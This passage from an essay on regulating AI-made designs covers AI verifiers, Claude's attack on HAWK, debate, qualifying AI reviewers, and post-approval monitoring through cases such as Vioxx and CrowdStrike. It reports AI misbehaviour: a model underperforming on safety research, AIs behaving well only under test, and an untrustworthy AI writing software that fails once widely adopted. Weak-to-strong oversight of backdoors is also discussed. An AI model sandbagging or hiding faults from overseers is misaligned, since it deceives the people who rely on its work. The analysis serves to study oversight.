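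The fresh verifier that read the specification before the code did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34. If there were no real difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 6 times in 1,000 (corrected p = 0.006). One fault involved an identifier that stops a customer from paying twice when a payment request is repeated. The builder had correctly tied the identifier to the user but never tested this, and its tests always missed the planted fault that tied it to a login session instead. The fresh verifier sometimes caught faults of this kind.

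GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none. It may have been the weaker model, so the result provides little evidence on whether using different companies' models helps. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) reports from experience that having models from different companies check each other is "extremely useful".

False alarms were rare per test, but they still blocked many correct programs. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and a correct program has to pass 100 of them, it has about an even chance of being blocked by at least one. In the study, the most effective verifier blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The original count of 14 was too high because the researchers' own software had been running some of the tests incorrectly. The builder had pointed this out in one run.

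The study is very small. The builder and the fresh verifier differed by only 12 faults, and they did equally well on one of the three services. The builder also never wrote a faulty program, so the study couldn't show whether a verifier would catch a real mistake, or whether two copies of one model would misread a specification in the same way. The second question matters most for a superhuman design, since people may be unable to notice a shared misreading.

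### The fall of HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signatures that will withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that advanced that May, after 18 months of evaluation.

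By July, experts had reviewed the cryptographic scheme HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of this grid could halve the scheme's strength in bits. Claude found such a symmetry. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions were still impractical to attack,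 but restoring their strength would have required doubling their key size. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

Saarinen notes that the designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. The human reviewers hadn't combined them, but an AI that could read the whole literature and try many combinations did. Finding such combinations seems like the best use for an AI reviewer, since specialists also failed to make the connections that would have revealed the flaws in MCAS and the 787 battery.

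The flaw was also easy to confirm. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Green warns that models are even better at producing results that look real but are misleading. Claude also found a theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard encryption method, that is faster than earlier attacks but still far too slow to run. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that Claude had found in a week.

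Engineers could often confirm an AI's warning about a flight program, as with the HAWK attack, by running the program on the dangerous inputs. A warning that a new molecule might damage the liver in one patient in 5,000 would be much harder to confirm.

AI can also help people dismiss false alarms. In June 2026, four researchers proposed a far more damaging attack on HAWK that depended on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days using AI models to test it. The number of attempts needed should have grown about eightfold when the problem size doubled, but a quantity closely related to it grew about 360-fold. He traced the discrepancy to one of the assumptions.

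### What if Claude had found nothing?

Suppose Claude had spent 60 hours on HAWK and reported no flaw. How reassuring this would have been depends on how often Claude misses flaws of that kind. If an approver starts with a 10% suspicion that a design has a serious flaw, and the AI misses such flaws with probability m, the remaining suspicion is

(0.1 × m) ÷ (0.1 × m + 0.9)

The suspicion falls to 2.7% if the AI misses a quarter of such flaws, but only to 8.2% if it misses 80%. Running the same AI again would help only if it could find something it missed the first time.

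A search that finds nothing can be misleading, as it was in Claude's early attempts to attack AES. Claude first reported that it had "found nothing because there's nothing easy to find," which was mostly evidence that it hadn't tried very hard. After the researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, the same model eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

An average miss rate can also hide a flaw that every model misses. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, the models missed between 14% and 35% of the breakable schemes, but none of them broke SIKE, even though the attack on it was already public. SIKE had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition before researchers found in 2022 that a laptop could break it in about an hour.

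The models had identified the right weakness in most of the schemes they couldn't break, but ran out of time to turn it into a working attack. An approver should therefore ask an AI reviewer to report suspected flaws as well as those it can demonstrate, and accept that more of the suspected flaws will be false alarms.

### Critique and debate

Even when an approver knows less than the AI reviewer, someone has to judge what the reviewer reports. In a method called critique, an AI points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Leike reported in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people found more flaws in written summaries when they could read an AI's critiques, although the effect was modest.

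In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that each AI will expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the disputed points. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about stories they hadn't read were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between AIs that had read the stories. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, and debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single AI.

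Results for much stronger AIs are less encouraging. Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which a weaker model oversaw a stronger one, and used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, with each model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91%, they estimated that the chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time at catching a backdoor hidden in code. The backdoor task is closer to what a certifier of AI-written software would face.

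Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that the honest debater may be unable to find. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain conditions, one of which is that small errors in individual steps don't change the conclusion.

The debaters in Khan's experiment could quote from the story, and software checked the quotations. For a drug designed by a superhuman AI, the decisive evidence from patients might not exist yet, and a debate can't supply it. Debate seems more useful for deciding what to test. One AI could argue that a floating foundation is safe while another tries to name a sea state that would break it, and engineers could then simulate those conditions.

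### Qualifying an AI reviewer

A large language model can't meet the usual requirements for an avionics tool that replaces a required check, so an approver would have to rely on measurements of how often an AI reviewer is wrong.

Planted faults are the most direct way to measure this. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to find all 300 of 300 planted faults for the approver to be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of such faults. Finding all 46 of Sion and April's faults would show only that it misses fewer than about 6.5%. The approver also needs to give the reviewer sound designs and count the false alarms.

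People can plant faults in a design they don't understand, for example by changing one part of a working program and running it to confirm that the change does harm. But such small changes may be poor substitutes for a mistake in the whole concept, such as relying on a single sensor. Two more problems, from Leike's talk, are that people tend to plant faults that are too easy to find and that an AI may recognize tampering without understanding what is wrong with the design.

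Famous past failures are poor test cases too, because the AI has probably read about them. Fluri and colleagues therefore included AIMer, a signature scheme whose weakness became public only after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models they tested on it could recover the secret with enough data, but none could in the two hardest settings. An approver could similarly keep a private collection of faults from recent incident reports.

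An AI reviewer might also do well on tests but put less effort into real work, much as one OpenAI model did on some safety research. Approvers could mix planted faults into real reviews so that the AI can't easily tell the tests from the real work. They would need to repeat the measurements whenever the developer changed the model.

Having a person sign off at the end doesn't fix a poor review. Tan cites evidence that both experts and beginners tend to accept a machine's advice too readily, and that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether or not they were correct. People can contribute more at the beginning. Sion and April propose that, before any code exists, a person approve a list of what the builder must demonstrate and the evidence required for each item. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, so people could still read it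 even if they couldn't read the program.

An AI can help write that list. In the study, verifiers that began with the specification often flagged points it left open, such as whether to ignore capitalization in languages other than English. But none flagged the question of whether an administrator should be able to read everyone's private documents. The specification didn't contain the answer, so someone responsible for the service would have had to decide.

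## Can staged release and monitoring catch what approval misses?

A trial of 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that harms 1 patient in 10,000. If doctors later prescribe the drug to 5 million people, it will harm about 500 of them. Regulators in all three fields therefore keep watching a design after they approve it, and can restrict it or take it out of use.

### What happens after approval

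The FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. It can require a company to run more studies or strengthen the label's warnings, and it can remove a drug from sale. Since 2007 the law has also required the FDA to look for harms itself. The Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* describes the resulting national surveillance system, which relies heavily on insurance claims.

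Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had a safety event, meaning a new boxed warning (the strongest kind), an official safety communication or a withdrawal. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a much higher rate, 36 of 52 (69%), for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. But that count includes ordinary label warnings. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had one of the more serious events that Downing and colleagues counted.

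Harmful drugs tend to be withdrawn slowly. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of a harmful reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal.

Regulators also can't rely on companies to finish follow-up studies. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift at the FDA toward gathering more of the evidence after approval, which works only if companies do the studies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

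In aviation, airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults to the FAA, often within days. If the agency finds a dangerous condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly those aircraft without complying. The directive for the Boeing 787 counter that overflowed after 248 days required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. The FAA can reach every operator because it knows who owns each aircraft, but it can still choose too weak a remedy. After the first 737 MAX crash, it issued instructions for pilots and let the airplanes keep flying.

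Structures depend on inspection. The United States began requiring regular bridge inspections after the Silver Bridge, between Ohio and West Virginia, collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. Inspectors now visit most highway bridges every two years, but they can still miss cracks. In 2021 they found a steel beam almost completely broken on a highway bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis, and drone video showed that the crack had been there two years earlier. Investigators thought nobody could have found the crack that destroyed the Silver Bridge without taking the joint apart. Sensors can help, but engineers have to know roughly how a structure might fail to decide where to put them.

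### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999. It was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000, a large trial called VIGOR found about five times as many heart attacks among patients taking a high dose of Vioxx as among patients taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart.

The FDA had these results by June 2000 and added information about heart attacks to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after VIGOR. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that the trial compared the drug with a placebo in 2,587 patients and ended treatment early.

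Researchers could have found the danger much sooner by combining existing trials, as *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) later did. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The increase didn't clearly depend on whether the comparison group took naproxen, a different painkiller or a placebo, which counts against Merck's explanation. Other researchers later reached a similar conclusion from unpublished trials, but MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that they got the data only through lawsuits against Merck, and that Merck rejected their analysis.

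Health records might also have revealed the danger of Vioxx (rofecoxib). *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* finds a strong association between the drug and heart attacks in European records from the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) compares British patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. This method would have detected the problem within two years of the launch, and a more conventional method would have done so within three. The researchers in both studies knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator who screened every drug for every illness would also get many false alarms.

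Estimates of the harm vary widely. David Graham, a drug-safety official at the FDA, told the Senate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Graham's superior disputed the figures at the hearing. Graham's study of patient records implied nearly 28,000 cases.

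Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the worldwide total could have been 1.3 million, counting strokes. They multiplied more than 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients seen in APPROVe. Their estimate is probably too high, because APPROVe was designed to treat people for three years, and many users must have taken Vioxx for only a few weeks.

Heart attacks among Vioxx patients could be counted without understanding how the drug worked. But heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, and it wanted 95% certainty that a drug was harmful. Requiring that much certainty that a drug works before approving it protects patients from useless drugs, but requiring the same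 certainty of harm after approval makes a harmful drug harder to remove.

### When learning from use works

Monitoring worked fairly well in the antifreeze poisonings of 1937. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company shipped 633 crates of the poisonous medicine. Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths about a month later, and a laboratory found antifreeze in the medicine. The FDA then sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the 234 gallons that remained.

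They succeeded because the deaths were sudden and obvious, a laboratory could trace them to the medicine, the poison harmed only those who drank it, and most of it was still in bottles that inspectors could collect. Learning from use depends on five conditions: people can see the failures, trace them to the design, limit the harm to those exposed, notice it before most users have adopted the design, and undo the release. With Vioxx, people largely could not see the harm, trace it to the drug, or notice it before most users had adopted the drug.

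Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses cars as an example of a product that meets conditions like these. Faults tend to show up in test crashes or on quiet roads, and the worst case is usually a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI systems will be different, partly because they might behave well only while people are testing them. A molecule or a beam can't do that, but some AI-made designs would fail the conditions for other reasons, as three imaginary examples show.

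| Condition | Drug that causes harm after ten years | Organism that reproduces | Software copied to every power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Only if the illness is unusual | Perhaps not until it has spread | Yes, as blackouts |
| People can trace them to the design | With good long-term records | Yes, from its DNA | Yes, if the logs survive |
| Harm stays with those exposed | Usually | No | Only while few grids use it |
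| Harm appears before wide use | No | Often not | Only with a staged release |
| People can undo the release | They can stop sales but not reverse past doses | Probably not | Yes, if the old software is ready |

#### The drug

Suppose 500,000 new patients start taking a drug each year, and it gives 1 in 10,000 of them a rare liver disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, so suppose the regulator hears about one case in ten and becomes suspicious after three reports. To have a 95% chance of receiving three reports, it must expect about 6.3, which requires

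6.3 ÷ (0.1 × 1/10,000) = 630,000 patients

If the disease appears immediately, the drug reaches that many patients in about 15 months and harms 63 of them. If the disease takes ten years to appear, the regulator has to wait about 11 years and 3 months, and by then 5.6 million people have taken the drug. About 560 of them will get the disease. It hasn't appeared yet in roughly 500 of those patients, and stopping sales won't help them if the drug has already done the damage.

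A staged release could limit this. If the regulator allowed only 50,000 patients to take the drug and followed every one of them for ten years, about five would get the disease, and there would be an 88% chance of seeing at least three cases. But everyone else would have to wait ten years for the drug.

These calculations assume that the disease is otherwise rare. If 1 in 100 patients would get it anyway, researchers would need to compare about 16 million users with 16 million similar people to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 1 case in 10,000. Doctors have caught a long-delayed harm when it was distinctive enough. In 1971 a team in Boston reported on eight young women with vaginal cancer, which is extremely rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the hormone DES during pregnancy, up to two decades earlier.

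#### The organism

An AI might design a microbe that breaks down plastic waste. Once the microbe is living in soil and rivers, nobody can recall it. Australia imported about 100 cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging its sugar cane, and by common estimates now has around 200 million.

Designers can add safeguards, such as making the microbe depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. American guidelines for engineered microbes set a target of fewer than 1 cell in 100 million surviving outside containment. A liter of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so a microbe that barely met this target could leave 10,000 survivors per liter. The survivors could multiply and evolve, and after enough generations the organism in the river would differ from the one the regulator approved. Stages can still help while the microbe is in sealed tanks, but after its release regulators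 could do little except monitor it.

#### The software

Suppose an AI writes a program that runs power grids more efficiently than any human-designed one. A blackout would be obvious, and engineers could reinstall the old program without knowing why the new one had failed. Staged release suits this case best, as long as the program is introduced gradually. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which would be harder to do for a grid's computers during a blackout.

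A trial on one grid is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If the program fails on any one grid once every 50 years on average, a one-year trial has about a 2% chance of revealing the fault. Once 100 grids use the program, there would be about two failures a year across them. People could probably cope with that if the failures happened separately. But if a solar storm triggers the fault, all 100 grids could lose power at once. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables supposedly independent systems.

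Staged release also works only if the early copies behave like the later ones. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers noticed the difference in 2014 when they measured emissions on the road. An untrustworthy AI could write a program that works normally until most grids depend on it, and monitoring the first grid would then give false reassurance.

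### Where approval itself fits poorly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether FDA-style approval would suit the most advanced AI models. They argue that it works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, see that tests are taking place, and measure well-known risks such as liver damage. They think AI models meet these conditions poorly, though they don't claim this is permanent.

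One problem with approving AI models is that developers and customers can change them after release by training them further or connecting them to other software, and it isn't clear when the result counts as a new model that needs approval. This problem mostly disappears for AI-made artifacts, because a molecule or a bridge stays the same however strange its design is. It still applies to software that its developer keeps updating, and even more to the microbe, which evolves on its own.

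The FDA already has a partial solution for medical software. In 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a plan for future changes along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what new risks they could bring. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans could retrain it on images from new scanners if each version passed the agreed tests. Changing the program's purpose would normally need new approval. This approach suits an AI-made program that keeps improving, but the manufacturer has to be able to say in advance what will change. A manufacturer that couldn't predict the code might still be able to specify limits on the program's behavior.

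Unknown harms are a more serious problem, and Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know most of the places to look for trouble, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, let alone assign probabilities. Financial regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when they ran stress tests but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices. The problem is also serious for superhuman designs. Regulators check the liver because earlier drugs damaged it, but a molecule that works in a completely new way could cause harm that no standard test measures.

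The last major problem is that the risks can spread. A failed drug candidate usually goes unused, whereas someone could steal an unapproved AI model and run it elsewhere. One country's approval rules also give limited protection against a foreign model that can cause harm across borders. The microbe and, to a lesser extent, software pose the same problem, but a bridge does not.

Carpenter and Ezell also explain that drug companies usually cooperate with the regulator because most of their profits come from newer products, and they want it to trust them when they submit the next one. This incentive could weaken if AI makes design so cheap that a small company can form around a single drug and close after selling it.

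Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning in steps how to adapt approval to AI. Governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to develop better tests and definitions. The FDA developed this way. Under a 1906 law, it could act against most drugs only after they were on sale, and it gained the power to demand evidence of safety, and then of effectiveness, decades later. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the most severe harm comes first, people may not be able to recover and apply the lesson. The five conditions for learning from use therefore apply to the rules as well as the designs.

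### The case against approving first

People also die when prior approval delays something useful. If 100,000 heart patients a year were waiting for a new drug as effective as aspirin was in the ISIS-2 trial, each year of delay would lead to about 2,400 deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had cut the number of new American drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. New drugs also became rarer in Britain over that period, so the law probably explains only part of the drop. If AI produces many more good designs, slow approval will delay more of them.

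People notice the losses from delay less than they notice a disaster, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. But delay can also save people. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to clear the sedative thalidomide. Graham puts the number of children born with thalidomide-related defects overseas at 5,000 to 10,000, while *Certified Safe* gives 17 for the United States.

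A second objection is that the standards may be arbitrary. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) criticizes the US government for using export controls that led Anthropic to shut down its Fable model for several weeks. Londoño says the public never learned what had made the model too dangerous to release or what later made it safe enough, and calls the standards "seemingly arbitrary." Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval as slow and open to political abuse, but concedes that it would at least offer due process and some predictability. This criticism is therefore strongest against secret, improvised decisions, and published standards with a right of appeal would answer much of it.

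The main reply to both objections is that regulators have the most power before a product goes on sale. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a summary of a discussion among experts, argues that companies have the strongest incentive to comply at that point and that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterwards. The unfinished follow-up studies and the long dispute over Vioxx support this. Approval also forces companies to produce evidence they might otherwise never collect.

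A regulator should demand more evidence before release when the five conditions hold less well. If a drug treats a fatal disease and its side effects appear within weeks, a regulator can reasonably approve it early and follow every patient. Nearly all of the evidence on the microbe has to come before release.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer for a superhuman design. An official may feel uneasy about a program that nobody understands, even if it has passed every test, but unease gives the developer no standard to meet. To be fair, the official would have to say what further evidence would be enough, such as two years on one small grid without an unexplained shutdown.
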